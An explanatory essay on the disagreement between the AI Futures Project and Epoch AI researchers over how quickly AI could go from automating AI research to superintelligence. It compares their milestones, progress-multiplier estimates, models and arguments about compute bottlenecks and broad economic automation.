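# The dispute between the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI researchers over takeoff speed

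## The two groups and the question between them

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from automating AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, thinks this could take about a year. Most researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, think that is unlikely, as do several people who have left Epoch. They expect the need for computing power, data and real-world work to slow progress.

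The fast view reached a wide public through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which an American company, "OpenBrain", automates its programming early in 2027. Its AIs then do more and more of the research that produces the next AIs. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in an interview with Filan (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the story takes about a year to go from automated coding to superintelligence.

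The year in the title of AI 2027 is only part of its claim. When AI will be able to do AI research is a separate question from how fast things move afterwards, so someone could put the date a decade later and still expect the same pace from then on. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

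Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, instead held the date fixed and varied what came next. In her scenario, AI in 2028 can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On a fast view, AI that improves its own software becomes vastly superhuman within months, and soon afterwards produces technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On a slow view, AI still improves AI, but the feedback loop only gets going once machines also do the physical work it depends on, so the transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, because they think automated science would speed up research only modestly or just maintain its old pace. All three views are compatible with very early automation.

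Cotra measured takeoff by years of technological progress per calendar year. The classic definition, which she traces to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from AGI to superintelligence. She finds both terms slippery, and the AI Futures Project has largely replaced "AGI" with a series of narrower milestones.

### The milestones

The series begins with the automated coder (AC), an AI that can do all of a leading company's programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, an AC exists once the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *AI 2027* used a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company would be if it had 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times faster.

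An AC still leaves humans to set the direction of AI research, pick the experiments and work out what the results mean. The project calls this skill research taste, and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has it too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined the SAR by another choice, in which the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

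Beyond that point the milestones concern how far AI exceeds people, and over how wide a range of work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model from the end of December 2025, has three:

- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the company's top human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or exceeds the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work.
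- Superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These definitions are more exact than "AGI", but a phrase like "twice the gap" needs a scale of ability, and most kinds of work have no agreed scale. The AI Futures Project also describes its translation from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough. This is a weakness here, because an AI that excels at improving AI might still lag at other kinds of work.

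The length of a takeoff also depends on where it is measured from. The project usually measures from the automated coder, so its figures include the time AI needs to acquire research taste. Measuring from the SAR would give a shorter takeoff under the same forecast. In December 2025 Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 30% chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 60% for under three years.

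A software intelligence explosion would drive such a fast transition. In this scenario, AIs improve AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Better AIs find better algorithms, which produce better AIs, and each round takes less time than the one before. Ege Erdil, the most persistent critic of the idea among the Epoch researchers, calls it a "software-only singularity". Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, quantified it as a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress, sustained for at least a few months, while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He gave that about a 10% chance over the following decade.

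A fast takeoff does not strictly require such an explosion. The AI Futures Model includes growth in the supply of computing power, and in some of its simulations the software feedback dies down and superintelligence arrives only after more chips become available. People who reject the explosion can also still expect AI to be a major technology. Erdil finds a "broader economic singularity" quite plausible, in which AI takes over work across the economy and the resulting growth pays for the chips and data that further progress needs. He doubts that simulated researchers in a single datacentre could bring about a singularity before that happens.

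### The people

Daniel Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project. He was a governance researcher at OpenAI, where he worked on scenario planning, and was still there in 2023 when he first debated Erdil at length. Lifland specialises in forecasting AI capabilities and, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen, the third full-time author of *AI 2027*, previously founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Brendan Halstead co-wrote the group's 2026 forecast updates, including *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

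Affiliations on the Epoch side have changed more. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu helped run Epoch until the spring of 2025, when they left to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In August 2026 Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion for Mechanize's technology and staff, Dina reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind that month, reportedly along with more than ten Mechanize engineers, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind by November 2026. Matthew Barnett, who was at Epoch in early 2025, has also left. Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman take part in the dispute as Epoch researchers.

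Epoch has no single position in the dispute. Erdil's essay against short timelines appeared in Epoch's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, where contributors give their own views. He noted there that many others at Epoch expected full automation much sooner than he did.

Epoch had discussed the disagreement publicly a month earlier, in a March 2025 podcast. Erdil, the most cautious member of the staff, and Barnett, perhaps the most aggressive, compared their forecasts. Asked how long it would take for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running, Erdil said about 35 years and Barnett said closer to 10 to 15. Barnett thought Ho's expectations were near his own.

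Barnett and Erdil differed far less about how AI would change the world than about when. Barnett described what he called a standard "Epochean" view, on which most of the effect comes from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy and only a small part from brilliant artificial scientists, and Erdil agreed. This shared view matters more for takeoff speed than the gap between their dates, because it makes a transformation that happens entirely inside an AI company unlikely.

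### The 2023 discussion

Several of these arguments go back to November 2023, when Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, debated in writing for three hours. Habryka moderated the debate, published as *AI Timelines*, and asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

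Kokotajlo and Cotra reasoned mainly from computing power. They estimated how much of it an AI would need in training to do such work and when a developer would have that much, and they counted better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Erdil gave even odds that in 30 years he would judge a model of this kind, by the researcher Tom Davidson, to have captured all or most of the relevant considerations. He said he would have agreed with Cotra if he had fully believed it. His forecast was decades longer because he thought the approach might be importantly wrong, and in that case he saw no other clear path to AGI.

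This reflected a disagreement about how far to trust arguments with extraordinary conclusions. Erdil was wary of such arguments in general, because people can tell a compelling story for or against almost any extraordinary conclusion. The reply was that building models and debating them is a better guide than reasoning "wild, therefore unlikely".

The exchange closest to the later dispute concerned transfer learning, the ability to apply what was learned in one setting to another. Neither Erdil nor Cotra expected AI to get much better at it within a few years. Erdil considered this a main reason AI would not greatly speed up either the economy or its own development. Cotra answered that companies could compensate for this weakness by training AI directly on machine-learning engineering and AI research. If she was right, AI research could accelerate well before AI was competent at most other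 jobs.

Forecasts at both ends of the range have been partly wrong. In the March 2025 podcast, Erdil said he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and revenue, and he considered the revenue error more informative. He had thought leading AI companies might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, but now expected them to do so by 2028 or 2029. He also cut his estimate for remote work from 40 years to 30. A later commenter on *AI Timelines* found Kokotajlo's picture of 2024 somewhat too aggressive, but thought progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. None of this tested takeoff speed, because AI had not yet automated AI research.

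### The exchanges in order

The two sides have often made their cases separately. Patel, a podcaster, interviewed Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander in April 2025, and then Erdil and Besiroglu, whose outlook he presented as a totally different scenario. The guests in the two interviews were not answering one another. Erdil did respond to *AI 2027* by name in an essay that same month, explaining where he disagrees with it. In the table, "direct" means a conversation between the two sides or a piece that discusses the other side's work by name, and "parallel" means any other statement on the same questions.

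| Date | Exchange | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil debate in writing, with Habryka moderating | Direct |
| March 2025 | Erdil and Barnett compare their timelines on Epoch's podcast | Parallel; they mention Kokotajlo's views in passing |
| 3 April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues publish *AI 2027* | Parallel |
| April 2025 | Patel interviews Erdil and Besiroglu | Parallel |
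| 26 April 2025 | Erdil publishes his case for multi-decade timelines | Direct |
| End of December 2025 | AI Futures Project releases the AI Futures Model | Parallel in the main; direct where it discusses GATE, Epoch's model of AI automation |
| 2 April 2026 | AI Futures Project updates its forecasts | Parallel |
| 3 August 2026 | Filan interviews Lifland about *AI 2027* | Parallel |
| 16 August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues update the forecasts again | Parallel |
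| 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues sharply shorten them | Parallel |
| 27 November 2026 | Kokotajlo and Erdil talk on Patel's podcast | Direct |

The two sides' numbers are hard to compare because they are often forecasts of different things. Lifland's 30% was the chance that takeoff would last less than a year, counted from whenever the automated coder arrives. Erdil's 10% was the chance that a particular kind of acceleration would happen at all within a decade, so it also depended on how soon AI could do the research. His headline figure, a median of about 20 years, was for the automation of all remote work and did not measure takeoff speed in either sense.

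Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views are easier to compare in the November 2026 conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), where Patel asked both men about extreme superintelligence within the next few years. Erdil attributed their disagreement mainly to the software-only singularity, which he thought 10–20% likely over the next three years. He said Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely.

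## The AI Futures Project's argument for superintelligence within a year

The numbers behind the fast view come from a supplement to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, started from the scenario's superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027. They asked how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence if the company's stock of chips stayed the same. Their median answer was about a year. The argument has four premises:

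1. AI first automates the coding involved in AI research, and later the rest of the research.
2. This automation makes software progress many times faster than humans could make it alone.
3. Humans without AI would need years or decades to get from each milestone to the next, but that is a short time once divided by the speedup.
4. Each new milestone brings a larger speedup, so the later steps go quickly even though they are much harder.

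Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that sceptics expect two kinds of bottleneck. A shortage of computing power, for example, could slow AI progress, and the time it takes to build factories could slow AI's effect on the economy. With both bottlenecks, AI would improve and automate the economy gradually, over decades. *AI 2027* disputes the bottleneck in AI progress, arguing that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. Alexander attributed about half of all AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms.

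Another reason Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrated on software is that a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

### The distance between milestones

Premise 3 depends on an estimate of how far apart the milestones are, which Kokotajlo and Lifland measured in human-only years. For the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), this is the time the company's staff would need to build a SAR without using the coder for research. They assumed that the company keeps the same researchers and chips and does no training run larger than the one that produced the coder. In this forecast, a SAR is as good as the best human researcher and works 30 times faster, and the company runs 30 copies of it for each of its human researchers.

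They split the answer into cases:

- There is a 15% chance of no gap at all, because the first AI to master coding might already be a SAR.
- There is a 25% chance that the AI lacks skills which new training exercises could teach without more computing power. Designing those exercises would take about two years.
- There is a 30% chance that such training would need much more computing power than the coder did. Engineers would first have to make training more efficient, which would take about five years.
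- There is a 30% chance that the obstacle is scientific. Research might require an AI that learns from much less data, for example, or the difficulty of judging whether research is any good might call for new training methods. This would also take about five years.

If there is a gap, the combined estimate is four years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. The scientific case is the easiest to doubt because it requires predicting when someone will make a discovery that nobody has made yet. The two authors pointed out that the field had overcome many similar barriers in the previous decade, and they thought that most obstacles to a SAR in 2027 would also have prevented a superhuman coder that year.

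For the next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher (SAR), they used a formula that assumes diminishing returns. Each doubling of all the research ever done on AI software makes AI's research labour more valuable by a constant factor, so every further improvement takes more work than the last. They supposed that the world would have done about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matched the company's median researcher. Humans alone would then need about five more years to reach a SAR, bringing the total to 15, an increase of half.

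The jump from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large, so the total human work has to grow by 50% twice, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland also worked through a case in which the earlier stretch takes ten years instead of five. Doubling that estimate roughly triples this one, from 19 years to 60. Their 80% range for this step runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

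They estimated that the last step, to superintelligence, would take one and a half jumps of the same size. Only about half a jump was for extending the AI's superiority from AI research to every other cognitive task, because they expected many of its skills to carry over. This gives a median of 95 human-only years, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million years. They thought the upper figure was probably too high.

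Forecasters use a number, r, to express how quickly returns to research diminish. In this supplement, an r of 2 means that each doubling of total research effort doubles the value of AI's labour twice. If r is above 1, AI improves faster and faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred an r of about 4 from their own estimates. They reported that Tom Davidson, whose model Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had debated in 2023, estimated r at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2.

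The AI Futures Project estimated a much higher r than Davidson because they thought he undercounted the gains from better algorithms. He measured mainly how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old AI. That misses abilities the old algorithms would never have reached with any amount of computing power, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubled his estimate to allow for this, but they thought doubling was not enough. Their point seems fair and supports a higher r, but they admitted that gains of this kind are harder to measure, so it is unclear how much higher r should be.

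### The progress multiplier

The speedup in premise 2 is the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. The multiplier applies only to software. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with Patel, Kokotajlo estimated that a fivefold speedup in algorithms would make overall AI progress about 2.5 times faster, because the supply of computing power would still grow at its usual rate.

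As Lifland explained to Filan, dividing human-only years by the multiplier makes sense because the multiplier compares AI and humans facing the same problems at the same moment. The group did not apply the multiplier this way in its separate forecast of when AI would automate coding. It treated a doubling of research speed as a lasting doubling of progress, even though discoveries get harder to find, so the date it forecast was too early.

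Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5. They supposed that coding would go about 100 times faster, but people would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and work out what they meant. Most of the benefit would come from using the chips better:

| Effect of very fast coding | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| Putting all the chips behind the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
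| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catching bugs early and wasting fewer runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Designing more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots shared by copies of one AI | 0.8 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these come to 5.8. The AI Futures Project researchers extended the same method to the SAR and got 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They acknowledged that this was a reason to suspect the 5 as well.

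For the SAR they preferred two other methods. One started by supposing that every employee worked 30 times faster, which would leave a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. From informal polls of researchers, they estimated that someone with a tenth of the computing power would progress about 40% as fast, and they extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% gives a speedup of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the best researcher. Finally, they lowered the result to 26 because copies of one AI lack variety.

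The other method started from an earlier survey, in which five current and former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI progress would go if each employee had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get the effect on software alone, multiplied by the same 2.5 to get 24, and settled on 25.

The two results are less independent than they look, because both contain the factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The later multipliers depend on that survey even more. Respondents thought a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress about six times faster than one staffed by its median researchers, and that research taste accounted for a factor of about 3.25. The superintelligent AI researcher is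 two such gaps ahead of the SAR. Squaring 3.25 gives roughly 10, so its multiplier is 250. The authors then multiplied that by 8 to get 2,000 for superintelligence.

This extends a difference among humans to AIs that are better than any human. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that there is plenty of room for improvement beyond the best humans, because research ability seems to have a long upper tail with no sign of levelling off near the top. They thought AI might eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments. But they likened their uncertainty to that of a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

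The AI Futures Project uses the same idea to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. According to the objection, if AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times faster. They answered that an AI might choose experiments that are worth far more, which would speed up progress even if each experiment took as long as before. This is a good answer to the objection in that form, but it makes very high multipliers depend on research taste and on whether better taste can make up for a limited supply of computing power. Most of the Epoch researchers doubt that it can.

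### How the years become months

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the step from superhuman coder to SAR would take four years of human work. With a constant multiplier of 5, that would take almost ten months. But the AI improves along the way, so they let the multiplier rise smoothly from 5 to 25, which cuts the time to about five months.

If the multiplier were a quarter as large, rising from 1.25 to about 6, and nothing else changed, the same step would take 19 months. The table shows this calculation for all three steps, using the published medians.

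| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Time needed | With a quarter of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 19 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 14 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 8 months |
| Total | 118 years | | 10 months | 3.4 years |

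These times are close to the published simulation's medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. The forecast for the whole takeoff is a little longer, at about 13 months, because a step takes decades in some simulations.

A quarter is a large cut, but it would give the SAR a multiplier of about 6, which is not far outside what the authors thought possible. Their two preferred estimates had 90% ranges of 8 to 139 and 5 to 112.

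The one-year result depends even more on premise 4. Of the 118 years of human work, 114 come after the SAR. If the multiplier stopped rising at 25, those 114 years would take more than four and a half years instead of less than six months. A takeoff within a year therefore requires AI to go beyond the level of the best human researchers and quickly become far better than any of them, with these improvements continuing to speed up research on the same chips.

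The authors also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch about the first two steps. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years from superhuman coder to SAR, and three gave one year from there to the superintelligent AI researcher. Both estimates are longer than the authors' own 0.3 years, though still very short.

### The April 2025 interview

Kokotajlo and Alexander defended these numbers to Patel when the scenario came out. Patel found the conclusion so extraordinary that he asked why people shouldn't start by giving it a 0.01% chance and demand very strong evidence before raising that estimate. Alexander answered that there is no neutral starting point, and that AI has been progressing steadily for so long that something would have to stop it for nothing much to happen. That is a reasonable reply to someone who expects AI to stall, but it does not show that progress will become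 25 or 250 times faster. Someone who expects the old trend to continue also expects no takeoff within a year.

Kokotajlo added that people often confuse "continuous" with "slow". In the scenario, the multiplier climbs without sudden jumps, and the dispute is over how fast it climbs.

Patel then doubted that researchers were the scarce input. His contacts at AI companies had told him that the core team for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, had only 20 to 30 people. If more researchers were so valuable, he would expect Google to move all its best people onto such work. Kokotajlo largely agreed about the number of researchers, and the forecast assumes that adding more brings steeply diminishing returns. It also assumes that extra speed eventually stops helping. By the middle of 2027 in the scenario, he said, only the AIs' research taste and the computing power for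 experiments still matter much.

His answer fits the later part of the forecast better than the earlier part. In the written estimate for the SAR, most of the 25 comes from speed (a factor of 7) and numbers (a factor of 3), and raising everyone to the level of the best researcher adds only 2.5. Taste is the main source of the later rise to 250 and 2,000. The estimate of 25 therefore holds only if speed and numbers help a good deal even when computing power is scarce, which is what Patel was questioning.

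He also wondered whether AIs might have to learn from the outside world before they could learn as efficiently as people do, which would limit them to the pace of real events. Kokotajlo replied that AI research mostly happens on the company's servers, so AIs can learn from the results of their own experiments. He conceded that the process might go wrong for lack of contact with reality.

Kokotajlo and Patel came closest to comparing numbers directly when they discussed how long a huge population of AIs would need to learn to work together. The scenario allows six to eight months, and Patel suggested five years. Kokotajlo pointed out that AIs thinking 50 times faster than people would experience five years as 250 years, which he thought was more than enough. He could imagine it taking 18 months, or only two months. Neither man had evidence about organisations of this kind, since none has existed.

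### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Model replaced this calculation at the end of 2025. It doesn't use human-only years, which Lifland told Filan were the old method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. The new model simulates AI research from the early 2010s onwards. It is the first of the group's models to treat experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, as a separate input.

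In the model, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run and how much it learns from each. Faster coding lets it run more experiments, but only until its chips are fully in use. Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15 times if research taste stayed at today's level. Taste is not close to any such limit, and doubling it has the same effect as doubling the value of every experiment. The group therefore expects any very fast takeoff to come mainly from better taste.

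Lifland reduced the question to two quantities:

- M is how much AI's taste improves as software gets more efficient. If software becomes ten times as efficient, research becomes 10 to the power M times as productive.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the next tenfold gain in efficiency, the total stock of research has to grow by a factor of 10 to the power β.

If M is larger than β, AI's research speeds up by more than the difficulty increases, so each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. If β is larger, each round takes longer. The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity because it doesn't require more chips or better coding.

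With the project's median values, M is about 0.25 and β about 0.32. A tenfold gain in efficiency then makes research about 1.8 times as productive, but the next tenfold gain needs about 2.1 times as much research. The feedback is strong, but if taste is the only thing improving, each doubling of the multiplier still takes 20% longer than the last. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the one before.

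The uncertainty is wide, though. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* forecast. More chips and better coding can also partly make up for weaker feedback from taste.

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three. In the fastest simulations, the step from the SAR to superintelligence takes only months. Lifland's own odds were somewhat higher, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in automating the wider economy.

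The AI Futures Project attributed most of the slowdown in its forecast takeoff since *AI 2027* to its estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. *AI 2027* had only implied a figure for this. For the new model, the group looked at how fast AI had moved from average to the best human performance in other fields, and assumed that taste would improve similarly. Lifland told Filan in August 2026 that essentially nobody had publicly studied the question directly. The estimate that matters most for a fast takeoff therefore rests on an analogy. This is better than an unexamined guess, but choosing good experiments might be quite unlike the tasks on which AI has improved quickly, partly because it is harder to tell when a choice was good.

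### Whether the model assumes its conclusion

Some critics objected more to the framework than to its numbers. In an online discussion of *AI 2027* in April 2025, one participant argued that the basic assumptions largely determine the result before anyone chooses parameter values. The participant thought it would be more useful to find out whether a software intelligence explosion can happen at all than to refine the parameter ranges.

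One of the forecast's authors replied that the model does not assume an explosion. A substantial share of the simulations contain none, and a sceptic could enter other values and get a probability below 50%. Kokotajlo and Lifland's published 80% range for superintelligence also supports this reply, because it begins in June 2027 and ends after 2100, and a model that could produce only one outcome would not give such a wide range.

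But that defence has a gap, because the simulations varied the human-only times and kept the multipliers fixed at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed this among the forecast's limitations and attributed it to a lack of time. As a result, takeoff is slow in their simulations only when the research turns out to be hard, never because AI helped less than expected. Yet Erdil and others at Epoch think AI helping less is the most likely possibility, since they expect a limited supply of computing power to keep the speedup small. The forecast's very wide range therefore leaves out much of what the two groups disagree about.

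In the same discussion, the author sympathised with people who reject a whole framework and not just its settings, and felt somewhat that way about Epoch's GATE model. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, more efficient software in GATE does not feed directly back into research, because investment determines how much research happens. By default, GATE also caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level. They considered this far too low, and noted that Davidson's model allows a factor of a trillion. Someone who used GATE to argue against a fast takeoff could also be accused of building the answer into the model.

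When the AI Futures Project released its December 2025 model, its members still believed that the best researchers are far better than the median ones and that AI could go well beyond them. But after they changed how they estimated the growth of research taste and added experimental compute to the model, the typical simulation slowed down instead of speeding up. This suggests the critics were partly right. *AI 2027* did not assume an explosion, but its one-year median depended a good deal on how it set up the problem.

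Kokotajlo came close to agreeing. When the AI Futures Project released the new model, he wrote that he trusted it less on takeoff speed than on when AI would automate coding. He expected little evidence about takeoff over the following year, and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more at that stage than better parameter estimates. He still wanted to examine whether some research steps take time however much computing power a company has.

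## Whether AI research can be automated before most other work

In the AI Futures Project's one-year scenario, AI takes over AI research while people still do most other jobs. AI can then improve itself inside one company without waiting for the rest of the economy to change. Erdil doubted this order in his April 2025 essay, arguing that automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general, meaning any work people can do from home. He accepted that AI was already fairly good at coding and narrow reasoning, which can make automated research seem close. But he said that real workplaces are messy and that a researcher does much more than write code and reason about results.

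Erdil told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that his forecast covered "literally everything", so a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay the date by years. Besiroglu was slightly more optimistic and suggested cutting about five years, or 20%, from Erdil's forecast.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Erdil wrote with Barnett, comes closest to listing an AI researcher's tasks, which Erdil's own essay doesn't do. Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, only one of which was among the five most important. They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again found that many required physical presence or skilled use of a computer. They concluded that to replace researchers completely,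 AI would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with human teams, complete long projects and handle equipment.

Medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers, who don't prepare tissue samples or handle toxic materials. Apart from such physical tasks, the job requires teamwork, long projects and the use of many kinds of software. Many office jobs require the same skills, which gives some support to Erdil's comparison with remote work. But an AI company might still train AI systems in these skills for its own research before anyone does so for accounting or sales.

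Erdil's argument also affects the start of a takeoff more than its length. If AI mastered research and other remote work at the same time, it would already be good at nearly everything else when it could begin improving itself. The argument lengthens the takeoff mainly between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, because AI would still have to learn the messy parts of the job other than coding. Erdil's case for a slower takeoff after that point depends on his separate objection that a shortage of computing power would hold back research.

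### Moravec's paradox

Part of Erdil's case draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers easily do much of what people find hard, such as long arithmetic, but struggle with what people do without thinking, such as recognising objects and walking. The usual explanation is that evolution refined the brain for seeing and moving over a very long time, but hardly at all for arithmetic. Machines can therefore beat people by a huge margin at arithmetic but should have a much smaller advantage at tasks the brain does well.

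Erdil saw this pattern in how much faster computers were than people. He estimated that they were billions of times faster at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation. On more agentic tasks, in which an AI has to take many steps towards a goal, they were less than 10 times faster. His example was Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Such systems produce a lot of intermediate reasoning for each action, which takes time and computing power. He expected AI to become even slower and more expensive as people gave it longer tasks that mixed text with images and other material.

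For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a progress multiplier of 26 for the superhuman AI researcher, assuming it would work 30 times faster than a person. The same method would give a multiplier of about 15 if the AI were only 10 times faster, and about 4 if it were no faster than a person.

But Erdil's three speeds compare technologies of very different ages. Engineers have been making computers faster at arithmetic for decades, whereas Deep Research was months old when he wrote. An AI may well be slow at a task when it can first do it and much faster a few years later, so some of the decline could reflect how new the agentic systems were.

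Moravec's paradox can also support the opposite conclusion, that AI research will be automated before other jobs, if that research consists mostly of programming and mathematics. Both are recent inventions that the brain did not evolve to do, so AI might be expected to master them early. Erdil's conclusion follows only if most of the difficulty of AI research lies in judgement, coordination and keeping track of a long project.

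### The computing power needed to replace remote workers

Erdil also estimated when there would be enough computing power for AI to do all remote work. AI still needed more examples than people to learn the same thing, and its advantage seemed to shrink on newly automated tasks. He therefore assumed that AI workers would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replaced. As a rough threshold, he used the brains of everyone alive:

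1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, which makes about 10^25 for the whole world.
2. If the price of computing keeps falling at its current rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations in 20 years.
3. Spending $10 trillion a year on datacentres would then buy about 10^26 operations a second, roughly ten times as much as all human brains.

At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's datacentre chips combined could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second. By Erdil's measure, that equals about 4 million brains.

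Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives an earlier example of this reasoning. In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second and predicted human-level AI for 2029. His estimate of the brain's computing power was ten times Erdil's, yet his predicted date was about 16 years earlier. Much of the difference in dates is probably because Kurzweil was forecasting one human-level system, which needs far less hardware than the replacement for every remote worker that Erdil was forecasting.

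The same point weakens the estimate as an argument about AI research, because so few people do that work. On Erdil's figures, replacing 10,000 researchers would take about 10^19 operations a second, or 1/400 of the total capacity of NVIDIA's chips in 2024. *AI 2027* describes 30 AI copies for each human researcher, each working 30 times faster. Even then, a company with 1,000 researchers would need less than a quarter of that 2024 capacity. The estimate is a reason to expect that automating remote work as a whole will take a long time, but if anything it suggests that AI research could be automated first.

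Erdil considered the objection that AI workers would be more productive than people for the same amount of computing power. A company can train an AI once and run many copies, and it can use them to replace its best workers instead of average ones. He agreed that this would matter in the long run, but pointed out that AI already had these advantages and still wasn't earning much. In early 2025 the industry's revenue was about $10,000 a year for each H100, a leading NVIDIA chip, or its equivalent. That is close to world economic output per person, and revenue per chip had hardly grown since ChatGPT came out, although the models had become far more capable.

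This is good evidence against the idea that every chip would soon do the work of a large staff. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because an AI company doesn't sell most of what its own researchers discover. A better training method may be worth a great deal to the company without producing any revenue that year.

### The rival mechanism

The broader economic singularity that Erdil finds plausible corresponds to what the Epoch AI essay calls a "general automation explosion". As AI does more kinds of work, output grows. People invest part of that output in chips, factories and other equipment, which makes more automation possible. Companies also become more productive through experience. Barnett and Erdil thought this could make the economy grow ten or more times faster than it does today.

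Barnett and Erdil started from the sources of past growth. In the United States, output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. In official statistics, research and development (R&D) at private companies accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that. They added another 0.2 points for publicly funded research, bringing the total to about a fifth of the growth. Investment in more equipment and buildings explained about half. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so they expected most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary jobs.

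The two authors acknowledged that statistics might understate the value of research, since much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. But they calculated that even if research were responsible for all the productivity growth that extra equipment and labour do not explain, a given percentage increase in research spending would raise output only about half as much as the same percentage increase in labour.

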